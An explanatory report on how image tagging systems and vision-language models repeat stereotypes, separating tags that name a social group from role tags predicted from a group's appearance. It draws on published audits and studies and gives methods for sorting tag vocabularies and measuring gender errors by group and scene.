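# How image tagging systems perpetuate stereotypes: tags that name a social group and tags that follow a group's appearance

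## What an image tagger does, and two ways its tags can carry a stereotype

An image tagger is a program that takes a picture and returns words for what it shows, such as "beach", "dog" or "smiling". Search engines, photo libraries and social media platforms use taggers to sort and describe far more pictures than people could label by hand. When a picture shows people, the tags can repeat stereotypes. Researchers have found systems that tag female snowboarders as "man" and female doctors as "nurse".

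The two mistakes look alike but have different causes. The program chose "man," which names a gender, because of the snowboard, and "nurse," which names a job, because of features common among women, such as long hair. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) draws this distinction. It matters for testing and repairing a tagger, because fixing one cause may leave the other in place.

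### From picture to tag

A tagger starts from a vocabulary, the list of words it can attach to an image. In *Recognize Anything* (2023), Zhang, Huang and colleagues built one by splitting 14 million caption sentences into candidate tags, choosing by hand from the 10,000 most frequent, and adding part of the vocabulary of commercial products. They ended up with 6,449 tags for objects, scenes, attributes and actions, or 4,585 after merging synonyms. Their system also accepts words from outside the list. *OTTER* (2025) similarly combines a fixed set of categories with an open layer of tags.

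The program then needs training images with labels. Zhang and colleagues drew most of theirs from captions that already accompanied pictures on the web, so that a caption like "a man on a snowboard" yields the labels "man" and "snowboard". Because captions leave a lot out, the team trained a first model on them and used its output to add tags, which took their smaller collection of 4 million images from 12 million tags to 39.8 million. They also cleaned the labels. For each tag, they grouped the matching image regions by similarity and dropped the tag from the 10% that fitted worst. Both steps remove ordinary errors. Judging from the method rather than from measured results, they could also favour the typical case, since a model that already links snowboards with men will add "man" to more snowboard pictures, and an untypical example of a tag is more likely to count as an outlier.

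During training, the program adjusts itself until its output agrees with the labels. It converts each picture into image features, numbers that summarise shapes, textures and their arrangement, and uses them to compute a score for every tag. In Recognize Anything, the tags do not influence one another's scores, so the program would score "woman" and "nurse" separately from the same features.

A score threshold determines which tags the user sees. The documentation for Amazon's *DetectLabels*, a commercial tagging service, gives the example of a coastal picture that scores 98.5 for "lighthouse", 79.2 for "rock" and 75.1 for "sea". The default threshold is 55, so all three tags appear. A customer who raises it to 80 gets only "lighthouse".

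Even if a tagger scored perfectly, someone would still have to decide which words belong in its vocabulary and which are worth showing. Katzman and colleagues contrast tagging with object recognition, which aims to list every object in an image and whose output often goes to another machine, such as a car that must avoid obstacles. Tagging aims to identify what is salient, and people usually read the result. In their example, a picture of women suffragists marching is tagged "people", "walking" and "street", which are all correct but omit what the picture is about.

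Image descriptions for blind users show how many such choices a company makes. Facebook (2016) introduced automatic descriptions that a screen reader speaks aloud, such as "Image may contain three people, smiling, outdoors." Its engineers chose the list of concepts and required a precision of at least 0.8 for each, meaning that at least four in five pictures given a tag show what it names. Blind participants in the company's research found spoken confidence ratings ominous or robotic, so Facebook (2017) removed the ratings and kept only concepts that cleared a high threshold. Listeners therefore hear a tag without its score and cannot check it against the picture. By 2021, the system covered more than 1,200 concepts, opened every description with "May be", and excluded concepts it could not identify reliably (Facebook, *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind*, 2021).

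### Stereotypes and representational harm

A social group is a set of people whom a society treats as belonging together, for instance by gender, race, religion or age. Katzman and colleagues stress that societies make these groups, and that their boundaries shift and remain in dispute. A group tag, like "woman" or "Asian", labels a person as a member of such a group. A role tag, like "nurse" or "beautiful", describes a job, activity or trait without naming a group. Studies of gender tags mostly rely on perceived gender, which an annotator assigns from the picture and which may differ from how the person identifies.

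Katzman and colleagues define stereotypes as over-generalised beliefs about social groups that reproduce harmful social hierarchies. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) defines stereotyping more plainly, as making assumptions about an individual because of the group they seem to belong to. This second definition does not mention hierarchy. Tagging the doctor as a "nurse" easily meets both definitions, since the error moves a woman from a job with authority to a subordinate one. The hierarchy is less obvious in the snowboarder example, and Katzman and colleagues do not explain it.

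Stereotyping is one kind of representational harm, which is harm done by the way a group is depicted or described. It contrasts with allocational harm, where members of a group unfairly lose an opportunity or resource such as a job or a loan. A representational harm concerns the standing of the whole group, including members who never appear in a picture. Katzman and colleagues identify four types that taggers can cause:

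- Reifying presents a social group as natural and fixed, as when a system offers two genders and assigns them from appearance.
- Stereotyping repeats an over-generalised belief about a group, as when a female doctor receives the tag "nurse".
- Demeaning suggests that a group deserves less respect, as when Google Photos applied "gorillas" to a picture of Black people.
- Erasing leaves a group, or things central to its identity, unrecognised, as when people in hijabs do not receive the tag "person".

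Reducing one of these harms can increase another, since deleting a risky tag may erase the group it named. Another concern is that taggers deny people the chance to identify themselves. Katzman and colleagues treat this as a harm to individuals, while *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022), which borrows their taxonomy, counts it as a fifth type of harm.

A tagger can also stereotype people when all its tags are correct. Katzman and colleagues cite systems that tend to give men tags for professions and women tags for appearance. The snowboarder and the doctor are simpler cases because their tags are wrong.

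### Two routes to a wrong tag

This report uses the labels "group-tag route" and "proxy route" for two ways a tagger can perpetuate stereotypes, which Katzman and colleagues do not name. In the group-tag route, stereotyping arises because a system has to apply group tags and relies on associated visual features to do so. In the proxy route, it arises because a system applies a role tag based on features common in a group. Hair length is a proxy feature when it helps to predict a job.

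The snowboarder shows how a tag that names a social group can carry a stereotype. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied captioning programs, which write a sentence instead of a list of tags but must also pick "man", "woman" or "person" from the picture. The training images came from COCO, a public collection in which people had written five captions for each photograph. In the portion used for the study, pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by about three to one, and snowboards appeared mostly with men. The annotators strengthened this pattern by sometimes writing "man" for a snowboarder whose gender was not clear from the picture.

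Training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label. A snowboard is plainly visible and usually goes with the word "man", while the rider may be small, turned away or covered in winter clothing. A program that has tied snowboards to "man" then uses the wrong word when the rider is a woman. Burns and colleagues mapped which parts of an image mattered most to the words "man" and "woman". With one mapping method, the most important point fell on the person in only 43% of the test images. Across all their test images, a standard captioner used the wrong gender for 34% of the women and 4% of the men. Its overall error rate on snowboard pictures was only about 7%, probably because few of the riders were women. "Man" is usually right for these pictures, which helps explain why ordinary training does not remove the association.

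*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) studied vision-language models, more recent systems that take images and text, answer in text, and are now often used to describe pictures. Unlike earlier systems, these models reported gender accurately when it was visible. The team then generated more than 800 images of people in 15 occupations with no visible sign of gender. Asked for a description, three of the four models almost always wrote "person". When told to guess, all four answered "male" for every firefighter, and also for 88% to 97% of hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. So tags that name a social group can still carry a stereotype when the person is hard to see, but a link between occupation and gender explains only part of this, because a model that followed the make-up of the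 workforce would have answered "female" for the hairdressers.

An experiment in *Grad-CAM* (2016) shows each step of the proxy route. The paper introduced a widely used method for mapping the image regions behind a classifier's answer. The researchers collected the top 250 search-engine pictures for "doctor" and the top 250 for "nurse" and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Men made up 78% of the doctors and women 93% of the nurses, so face and hairstyle predicted the right label most of the time. The maps showed that the classifier relied on those features. It labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors, although neither label refers to gender. It had scored well on held-out pictures from the same search engine, which presumably shared the skew, but its accuracy fell to 82% on the separate test pictures.

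Women and men in such pictures may also differ in dress or setting, so Fraser and Kiritchenko generated sets of nearly identical pictures, for instance of a person in hospital scrubs, that varied only in gender and skin tone. They asked four models to choose between two jobs, such as doctor and nurse. Over 20 pairs of jobs, all four models leaned towards the male-dominated job for men and the female-dominated job for women. The pattern is not always symmetrical. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) examined CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture, and found that it recognised male lawyers markedly more accurately than female ones, but recognised legal secretaries of both genders well.

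In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) asked eight vision-language models whether a person was a doctor or a nurse, showing them only a cropped face and allowing the answer "Cannot tell". On healthcare questions that a face cannot settle, including questions about illness and pain, the models gave a definite answer about 46% of the time on average. Across all subjects, the rate ranged from 5% for Ovis2.5 to 99% for Llama-3.2-Vision. These rates count every definite answer, so they show that many models will infer a role from a face, but they do not by themselves show that the models answered "nurse" more often for women than for men.

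Katzman and colleagues write that a system intended to apply group tags "will necessarily associate" visual characteristics with groups, whereas a system intended for other tags only "may" tie group features to an unrelated property. A photograph shows appearance and surroundings but not group membership, so a program can output "man" only by treating something visible as a sign of being a man, even if it labels every test image correctly. Which feature it uses can vary. Burns and colleagues built a captioner that relies more on the person and less on the scene, which weakens the link between snowboards and men. They acknowledge that it can still use clothing such as dresses to predict gender. A group tag's need for some visual association does not settle whether a particular association is a stereotype.

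A role tag, by contrast, can have visible evidence of its own. When the *Grad-CAM* researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures and kept the two classes the same size, the new classifier relied on the white coat, the stethoscope and the nurse's short sleeves, and it reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) deliberately varied the gender skew in the training data. When every doctor in training was a man, the classifier mislabeled many female doctors and male nurses in the cases where it relied on the face. Whether a tagger uses a group's appearance as a proxy for a role therefore depends on the training data as well as the task. The proxy is hard to avoid when a picture shows no other evidence of the role. A system that names a job from a cropped face, for example, has little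 besides appearance to use.

### One skewed data set, both mistakes

The same pictures can feed both routes. Applied to 250 pictures per job, the percentages in *Grad-CAM* give roughly these counts:

| Pictures | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 195 | 55 |
| Nurses | 18 | 232 |

Suppose a developer trains a tagger on these 500 pictures to name the job. The rule "woman means nurse, man means doctor" is right for 427 of them, or 85%. Another developer uses the same pictures to train a tagger that names gender. If the clothes match the jobs, the rule "nurse's uniform means woman, doctor's coat means man" is right for the same 427. Both rules fail on the other 73 pictures, where the job rule would tag a female doctor as "nurse" and the gender rule would tag her as "man". A tagger that uses both kinds of tag could make both errors on one photograph.

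A data set does not always contribute equally to the two ways a tag can carry a stereotype. Burns and colleagues describe earlier work on a collection in which Black and white people appeared about equally often in basketball pictures. Classifiers still learned to treat the presence of a Black person as a sign of basketball, possibly because the collection as a whole contained many more white people. Suppose a collection has 900 pictures of white people and 100 of Black people, with 50 basketball pictures in each group. The pictures tagged "basketball" are evenly split, so a developer who checked only those would find nothing wrong. But half of the pictures of Black people show basketball, compared with fewer than 6% of the pictures of white people, so a person's race strongly predicts the tag.

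## Sorting the tag list before any testing

Before running any pictures, a developer who has a tagger's vocabulary can sort the tags by whether they need a test for the group-tag route, the proxy route or both. The developer then knows which pictures to collect and what should count as an error.

Katzman and colleagues do not set out a way to do this, but their distinction suggests asking whether a tag names a group or implies one. A review of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, suggests also asking whether the property is visible at all. Together, that gives three questions for each tag:

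- Does it name a social group? "Woman" and "Asian" do.
- Does its meaning imply a group? "Waitress" names a job, but one that by definition a woman holds.
- Can a picture show the property? A picture can show a snowboard but not a criminal record.

A tag implies a group if it would become wrong when someone from another group took the person's place, in equivalent clothes and doing the same thing. "Waitress" implies a group because it would be wrong for a man who took over her tables, whereas "nurse" would still be right for a man who took over a nurse's shift. Many people's expectation that a nurse will be a woman should not count as part of the word's meaning, because the tests are meant to detect that expectation.

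| Tag | Names a group | Implies a group | What a picture can show | Route to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | yes | – | perceived gender only | group-tag |
| girl | yes, by gender and age | – | perceived gender and age only | group-tag |
| waitress | no | yes | serving at tables | both |
| businessman | no | yes | a suit or an office | both |
| bride | no | yes | wedding clothes | both |
| nurse | no | no | a uniform or a task, if in view | proxy |
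| doctor | no | no | a coat or a task, if in view | proxy |
| criminal | no | no | at most a single act | proxy |
| beautiful | no | no | nothing that settles it | proxy |
| smiling | no | no | the smile | proxy |
| snowboard | no | no | the object | proxy |
| kitchen | no | no | the room | proxy |

Seemingly harmless tags such as "snowboard" and "kitchen" matter even if a tagger applies them perfectly, because the things they name can cause errors in the group tags, as when a program writes "man" because a picture contains a snowboard. A tester can use these tags as a list of scenes and collect pictures of both men and women in each. The tags can also be wrong themselves, for example if a tagger adds "kitchen" to a picture of a woman in another room.

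A tester cannot tell from a picture whether the tag "criminal" or "beautiful" is correct. Court records could show whether someone is a criminal, but no record could show whether someone is beautiful. For "beautiful", a tester can therefore compare how often each group receives the tag but cannot calculate an error rate.

Katzman and colleagues mention "boyish" and "girly", which fit the scheme badly. Neither word strictly implies a group, since a man can be girly, but both contain a stereotype. The simplest test is to check whether the tagger ever uses them.

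### Why "waitress" needs two tests

Suppose a tagger wrongly applies "waitress" to ten pictures, six of men carrying trays and four of women eating in a restaurant. A single count of ten errors would hide the difference between two kinds of mistake. The tagger identified the men's job but got their gender wrong. It mistook the women for staff, possibly because it treated a woman in a restaurant as a sign of the job.

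The gender and job parts of the tag need different test pictures. A developer can test the gender part with pictures of men and women who all wait tables, comparing how often each group receives the wrong word. The developer can test the job part with pictures of diners, comparing how often women receive "waitress" with how often men receive "waiter". Replacing both words with "server" would remove the six errors on men, but the four diners would probably still get the wrong job.

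Sorting the tags should also include checking that mixed tags come in pairs. If a vocabulary contains "businessman" but not "businesswoman", the tagger must either misdescribe a woman in a suit or leave out her job.

### How ImageNet's person categories fared

ImageNet holds about 14 million pictures of 21,841 concepts, and developers have trained many vision systems on it. Its makers took the concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They collected pictures for each concept from search engines and paid online workers to confirm the matches. The concepts included 2,832 kinds of people. Yang, Qinami and colleagues reviewed these in two rounds in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019).

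In the first round, 12 graduate students marked any category that was offensive in itself or could offend if someone applied it wrongly. They judged 1,593 categories unsafe, of which 438 were offensive in any context and 1,155 were offensive only in some contexts, according to The Art Newspaper (2019). The students' instructions gave "woman", "Asian", "Christian" and "thief" as examples of words whose offensiveness depends on context. The unsafe categories therefore include both group tags and accusations, and a tester would need to separate the two.

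In the second round, online workers rated how easily each of the remaining 1,239 categories brought an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The median score was 2.6. "Skier" scored 4.5 and "cashier" 4.2, but "job candidate" scored 2.64 and "hobbyist" 1.2. Yang and colleagues recommended training only on the 158 categories that scored at least 4, about one in 18 of the original person categories.

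How easily a word brings an image to mind is an imperfect measure of whether a picture can show what the word means. "Daughter" scored 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although Yang and colleagues point out that a picture can show only that the person is female. The team also treated "nurse" as an obvious 5 and used it to catch careless raters. A uniform makes a nurse easy to imagine, but a stereotype could too, and the score does not distinguish between these two causes.

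Neither round screened for categories that imply a group, so "bridegroom" and "sister" both passed. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, found that "friend" and "stranger" also survived, though both depend on a relationship that no picture can establish. Even when a category can be recognised by sight, its pictures can be skewed. Yang and colleagues had workers annotate skin colour in a sample from each surviving category with enough pictures. They marked dark skin in 66% of the "rapper" pictures, compared with an average of 6% per category. A tag that passes the visibility check can therefore still need a test for proxy features.

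Few developers seem to have used the cleaned collection. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 ready-made vision models trained on versions of ImageNet and found only one that used it, although 20 of the models came out after its release. A developer who builds on such a model cannot assume that someone else has already sorted its categories.

### Guessing at what a picture cannot show

A program will learn whatever a tag's training pictures have in common, even if the tag names a property that can't be seen. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Bahamian". You can't always tell from a photograph that someone is Bahamian, but a search engine returns the most distinctive results, such as people in traditional costume. The workers who check the pictures also tend to answer "yes" when the evidence is weak. A program trained on these pictures could learn to identify the nationality by costume,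 or by hairstyle or skin tone if the pictures share those instead.

The same team tested how well a standard classifier learns such categories, using 143 kinds of people and 1,000 pictures of each, divided between training and testing. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. The classifier reached 64% on the categories that people found easy to imagine and 53% on the rest, so it had clearly found usable cues even where people could not easily say what to look for. Sometimes the cue was something other than a group's appearance. The classifier scored 89% on "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times) because many of the pictures showed ancient objects. High accuracy on an invisible property is therefore a reason to check which cue the classifier used.

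In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025), researchers told models to pick one occupation for a person "despite the limited context" and to explain the choice. The models had to name a job whether or not the picture showed one. One answer was "homemaker" because the person was smiling, another was "engineer", also because of a smile, and a third was "musician" because of dreadlocks and an open mouth. Such explanations may not reveal what produced the answers, and a smile is poor evidence for a job if it is used to support two unrelated ones.

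The risk is greater with a tag like "criminal". *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) used CLIP to compare pictures of people with lists of words. Among the words about crime, "terrorist" stood out for Middle Eastern people and "felon" for Black people. Neither is visible in a person's appearance. It is safest to leave such tags out of the vocabulary. If a developer has a reason to keep one, it should be among the first tags they test for proxy features.

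### Six commercial taggers on the same portraits

Companies that sell tagging services often do not publish their full vocabularies, so outsiders have to collect the tags before they can sort them. Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, did this for six services, using 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The portraits show 307 women and 290 men, who described themselves as Asian, Black, Latino or White. Everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and has a neutral expression, which makes it easier to attribute differences in the tags to the person's appearance.

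Three researchers sorted the tags into those that described a person's demographic group, those that described something observable, those that required an inference, and the rest. *Social B(eye)as*, a companion paper (Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2019), explains that the researchers sorted by hand because automatic tools might add their own biases. They allowed a tag to belong to several categories, so "girl" counted as both a feminine tag and an age tag.

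For each portrait, Kyriakou and colleagues counted whether a service used more masculine or more feminine tags. They also recorded how often it judged the person's looks, with tags such as "attractive", "cute" or "sexy":

| Service | Tagged as a man | Tagged as a woman | No clear gender | Portraits with a judgement of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 67 | 329 | 201 | none |
| Clarifai | 359 | 128 | 110 | 72% |
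| Google | 148 | 10 | 439 | 5% |
| Imagga | 465 | 1 | 131 | 98% |
| Microsoft | 434 | 13 | 150 | none |
| IBM Watson | 141 | 127 | 329 | none |

The services tagged the same portraits very differently. Imagga tagged only one person as a woman. It tagged 465 people as men, but about 180 of them were women, a precision of 61%. Amazon erred in the other direction, tagging about 60 men as women. Google usually avoided gender, but it gave its only tag about looks, "beauty", to 32 portraits, all of women.

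Some services also tagged properties that a portrait in a grey T-shirt cannot show. Watson tagged 34% of the people with an occupation or social role, such as "scientist" or "anchorperson". Its tags included both "orator" and "woman orator", a mixed tag that implies that orators are men by default. Clarifai applied "intelligence" to 55 portraits, 53 of which showed men.

A vocabulary without group tags still needs testing, because a tagger can treat members of a group differently without naming the group. The researchers found only one word for race across the six services, Clarifai's "multicultural". Yet Clarifai used fewer tags about attractiveness for Black people than for the other groups.

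The team collected these tags in October 2018. The services have changed since then, and some providers have withdrawn gender tags. The audit also used plain portraits, with no snowboard or kitchen in view, so it could not test whether objects and places influence the gender tags.

### When there is no list to sort

Barlas and colleagues found between 32 and 95 different tags per service. They also asked online workers in India and the United States to describe the portraits, and sorted the combined 2,823 tags by hand. Even a long list can therefore be sorted by hand, but many newer systems have no tag list.

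Developers who use CLIP supply their own labels, and *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) observes that the model will return some result for any category they invent. The researchers gave it 14 labels that combined race and gender, three related to crime and four for non-human categories such as animals. CLIP placed between 1.3% and 24.9% of people in a crime category, depending on their race. It was especially likely to give people under 20 a crime or non-human label. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that far fewer of them received one when the researchers added the label "child" and kept the model and pictures the same. A developer using such a system therefore has to sort the whole set of labels together and look for missing ones.

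The score threshold also affects which words need sorting. In the same research, labels such as "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men, began to appear when the researchers set the threshold as low as 0.5%. A list collected at a higher threshold could miss them.

Captioning programs and vision-language models can produce almost any word, and the prompt and the permitted answers determine whether the output names a social group or follows a group's appearance. Most of the models that described people without visible gender, for example, wrote "person" until told to guess. A prompt can also introduce a judgement that no tag list contains. Khazaie and colleagues included the question "Does this person look like a threat in this image?", which asks for something close to "criminal" without using the word. *VisBias* (2025) used multiple-choice questions about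 a person's income, education, politics and religion. Its religion question asks for a group tag and its income question asks for an invisible property, so one questionnaire can produce both kinds of tag.

A developer can adapt the sort to such a system as follows:

1. Write down the exact prompt and the answers it permits, and ask the three questions of what it requests. Check whether the model may answer "cannot tell".
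2. Run the prompt without a picture, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues did, to learn the model's default answer. If the answer is the same with a picture, the picture may have had little to do with it.
3. Collect outputs for a sample that shows different groups in the same roles and settings.
4. Extract the nouns, adjectives and verbs, a step that *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) automated for written stories.
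5. Rank the words by how strongly they go with a group, and sort them by hand from the top.

There are several ways to rank the words. Suppose "caring" appears in 30 of 100 descriptions of women and 10 of 100 descriptions of men. The odds are 30 to 70 for women and 10 to 90 for men, which gives an odds ratio of about 3.9. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* used this measure. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* instead compared how often a word and a group occur together with how often they would by chance:

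P(group, word) − P(group) × P(word)

For "caring" and women, this is 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, ten times the researchers' cut-off of 0.005. The two measures can disagree about rare words. A word that appears in 3 of 1,000 descriptions of women and 1 of 1,000 descriptions of men has an odds ratio of about 3, but scores only 0.0005 on the second measure, which is below the cut-off. A rare word may still be a serious insult, so it makes sense to check both rankings.

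The captioning researchers also tried to automate the sorting. They matched each word to a WordNet concept and compared it with existing lists, including Yang and colleagues' list of categories that are hard to picture. They flagged at least one suspect word in 65% of 17,360 captions, and 23% of the flagged cases involved something a picture cannot show. They call the 65% an upper bound because the method makes many mistakes. It matched "controller", usually a video game device, to the concept of an accountant, and flagged "street" as too specific where the reference label was "road". Such tools can shorten the tag list, but a person still has to read it, partly because WordNet lacks words such as "non-binary" and a program that relies on it can miss group tags.

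A sample of pictures reveals only the words the model uses to tag those pictures. If the sample contains no weddings, the developer will not learn whether the model calls every woman in a white dress a bride. The developer should choose pictures like those the system will tag in use, and repeat the sort whenever the model or the prompt changes.

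## Measuring errors in tags that name a group

To count errors in a tag like "woman" or "Asian", a tester needs to know the correct answer for each picture. For "snowboard", anyone can supply the answer by looking at the picture. For a group tag, the answer can come from the person pictured or from someone looking at the picture, and the two do not always agree.

### Who decides what is correct

Most test collections rely on onlookers' judgments of the people pictured. *VisoGender* (2023), a collection of pictures of people at work, bases perceived gender on signals such as facial features, hair and stereotypical clothing. In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), annotators chose between "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" and "unknown". The paper recommends referring to gender identity only where people can report their own.

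Collections with self-reported labels are rarer, partly because they cost more. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people who consented to the use and stated their own pronouns and ancestry. Collecting the pictures cost nearly $308,500, and checks, legal services and the data platform added about $450,000.

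Measured accuracy can depend heavily on which labels are treated as correct. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested the face-analysis services of Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on 2,450 Instagram pictures, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had used for themselves. The services' average accuracy was 98.3% for pictures tagged #woman and 97.6% for #man, but only 87.3% for #transwoman and 70.5% for #transman. They could not be right about anyone who used #agender, #genderqueer or #nonbinary, because they return only "male" or "female".

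Amazon's service classified 134 of the 350 trans men as female. Annotators labelling the same pictures might have made some of the same mistakes, and a test based on their labels would have counted those misclassifications as correct. A test therefore needs self-reported labels to measure how often a system misgenders people, because perceived labels only show how often it disagrees with an onlooker.

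Developers can still use perceived labels to test something narrower, such as whether a snowboard changes the gender tag, as long as the snowboard did not also influence the annotators. It did influence the COCO annotators who wrote "man" for snowboarders of unclear gender. Developers can reduce this problem by showing annotators the person without the surroundings and letting them answer "unclear".

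Annotators may need that option often. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) collected new gender labels from annotators for 5,413 COCO pictures that earlier researchers had labeled using captions. The new labels matched the old ones for 66.3% of the pictures and contradicted them for only 1.4%. The paper concluded that the other 32.3% could not reliably be given a single gender, for instance because the person was too small. A tagger is most likely to guess on those pictures, but they have no correct gender tag to test against.

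Machine labelling is cheaper but can introduce the same errors the test is meant to measure. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) warns that labels from a single model can reflect spurious correlations, and uses a consensus of several models instead. If the labelling model associates snowboards with men, it will label some female snowboarders as men, and a tagger that makes the same mistake will be scored as correct.

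Race labels are also difficult to test against because the same category name can cover different people in different collections. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, took four collections that sort faces into Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, trained classifiers on each, and compared their predictions for the same faces. The classifiers agreed much more on some categories than on others. Among people labelled White, they were most likely to agree on those who were blond. A tagger can therefore score well on "White" or "Asian" by recognising the people who look most typical of the category, especially if annotators left others out of it. Testing against more than one collection would show how far the error rate depends on the labels.

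High scores are common when the pictures are clear. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) reports that every model tested agreed with annotators on more than 94% of 204,671 pictures, with "male" and "female" as the only options. But Katzman and colleagues treat a system that appears to apply gender tags perfectly as a sign of reifying, because they hold that perfect gender tagging is impossible. A perfect score against perceived labels means that the tagger and the annotators interpreted the same outward signs in the same way. A perfect score against self-reported labels means that nobody in the test set had an appearance that misled the tagger, so neither score shows that gender is visible.

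### Errors by group and by scene

Suppose a tester has 400 snowboarding pictures with reliable labels and gets these results:

| | Pictures | Tagged "man" | Tagged "woman" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 294 | 6 | 2% |
| Women | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| All | 400 | 324 | 76 | 9% |

The overall error rate of 9% mainly reflects the tagger's accuracy on men, who make up three quarters of the pictures. A woman is 15 times as likely as a man to get the wrong tag. The tagger also makes snowboarding look more male than it is, since it applies "man" to 81% of the pictures when 75% show men. If men also made up 75% of the training pictures, this is bias amplification from the activity to the predicted gender, which researchers write as T→A.

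A tester can express the difference between the groups as a single number. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, subtract the error rate for women from the error rate for men:

gap = (wrong tags for men ÷ men) − (wrong tags for women ÷ women)

Here the gap is 2 − 30 = −28 percentage points, and the minus sign means that women fare worse.

To find out how much of this is associated with the scene, the tester needs pictures of women in neutral scenes, such as a plain street. If the tagger misgenders 8% of them, the snowboarding scene is associated with the other 22 points. With 100 women in each kind of scene, chance would leave the 22-point figure uncertain by about 10 points either way, so a much smaller test could easily miss the effect or exaggerate it.

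The comparison shows only an association, because snowboarders are also harder to see than people in a plain street. A tagger that answers "man" whenever it lacks evidence would misgender many women and few men in these pictures, even if it had learned nothing about snowboards. If the tagger instead guessed at random when it could not see someone well, men's error rate should have gone up too.

Errors can also depend on hairstyle, and comparing only scenes would miss this. When Xiang, Andrews and colleagues tested CLIP on their pictures, it frequently misgendered people whose hair did not fit the gender stereotype, such as people with long hair who use "he".

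#### When the tagger gives no gender

Many taggers sometimes apply no gender tag, and a tester has to decide how to count these cases. Suppose that in the snowboarding example the tagger had written "person" for 40 of the 70 women it got right. The error rate for women stays at 30% if "person" counts as correct, but rises to 70% if it counts as a miss. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia count a caption without a gendered word as correct, while other studies count it as a miss, so the results are not directly comparable. It is safer to report separately the shares of each group that were tagged correctly, tagged incorrectly and given no gender tag.

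The third share can differ between groups. When Xiang, Andrews and colleagues gave CLIP a set of labels that included one for unspecified gender, CLIP assigned that label to 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of people who use "she". They interpret this as CLIP treating men as the default kind of person.

The wording of the request also affects the measured errors. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia tested six openly available vision-language models on 2,130 COCO pictures, half of men and half of women, each showing one person of clear gender. When the models wrote captions, the gap between men and women was under 2 points for all six. The researchers then showed the models *VisoGender* pictures of two people and compared how likely each model was to continue a phrase like "the doctor and" with "his" or "her". In this test, MiniCPM-o 2.6 made far more errors on women, with a gap of −45 points,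 and Phi-3.5-vision made far more on men, with a gap of +36.

Example answers in the prompt had a similar effect. On *VisoGender* pictures of one person with a work object, MiniCPM's gap was −27.5 points with no examples and +27.2 points with eight examples that all showed women. Error rates therefore depend on both the model and the prompt, so a developer should measure them with the prompt the product will use.

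### The same people in a dress shop and a garage

Ordinary photographs make it hard to isolate the effect of a scene, because different people appear in different places. In *To "see" is to stereotype*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2021) solved this by pasting each of the 597 portraits from the earlier audit by Kyriakou and colleagues onto eight backgrounds, which produced 4,776 pictures. The people in the portraits had stated their own gender. Four of the backgrounds were stereotypically feminine (a wedding dress shop, a nursery, a home kitchen and a kindergarten) and four were stereotypically masculine (a mechanic's garage, a professional kitchen, a sports bar and a university classroom).

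The team checked the stereotypes by asking online workers to rate each background from 0 (feminine) to 10 (masculine). The median rating was 0 for the dress shop and 9 for the garage, but a neutral 5 for both the kindergarten and the university classroom. In December 2019, the team ran the pictures through five commercial taggers. As in the earlier audit, they based their results on whether there were more masculine or feminine tags.

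Most of the taggers used fewer gender tags when the portraits had a background. A tagger returns a limited number of tags, so tags for the scene can replace tags for the person. Watson used no gender tags in five of the eight settings. Imagga tagged at most one person as a woman in any setting. Amazon tagged 329 of the plain portraits as women, but against the garage background it tagged none as women and 208 as men.

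Clarifai recognised nearly all the backgrounds and still used many gender tags. Barlas and colleagues published its totals for each setting, along with F1 scores, which combine how many members of a group a tagger finds with how often its tag for that group is right. Together, these allow an approximate reconstruction of what happened to the 307 women and 290 men:

| Setting | Women: tagged as women | Women: tagged as men | Women: no clear gender | Men: tagged as men | Men: tagged as women | Men: no clear gender |
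|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain portrait | 128 | 70 | 109 | 289 | 0 | 1 |
| Dress shop | 298 | 0 | 9 | 115 | 72 | 103 |
| Garage | 17 | 116 | 174 | 288 | 0 | 2 |

Every row uses the same faces, so the difference between the dress shop and the garage cannot come from the people. Clarifai tagged 38% of the women as men in the garage and almost none in the dress shop, where it tagged a quarter of the men as women. It also tended to omit the gender tag when the person did not fit the setting. In the garage, more than half the women received no clear gender tag, compared with hardly any of the men. A test that counted a missing gender tag as correct would not detect these omissions.

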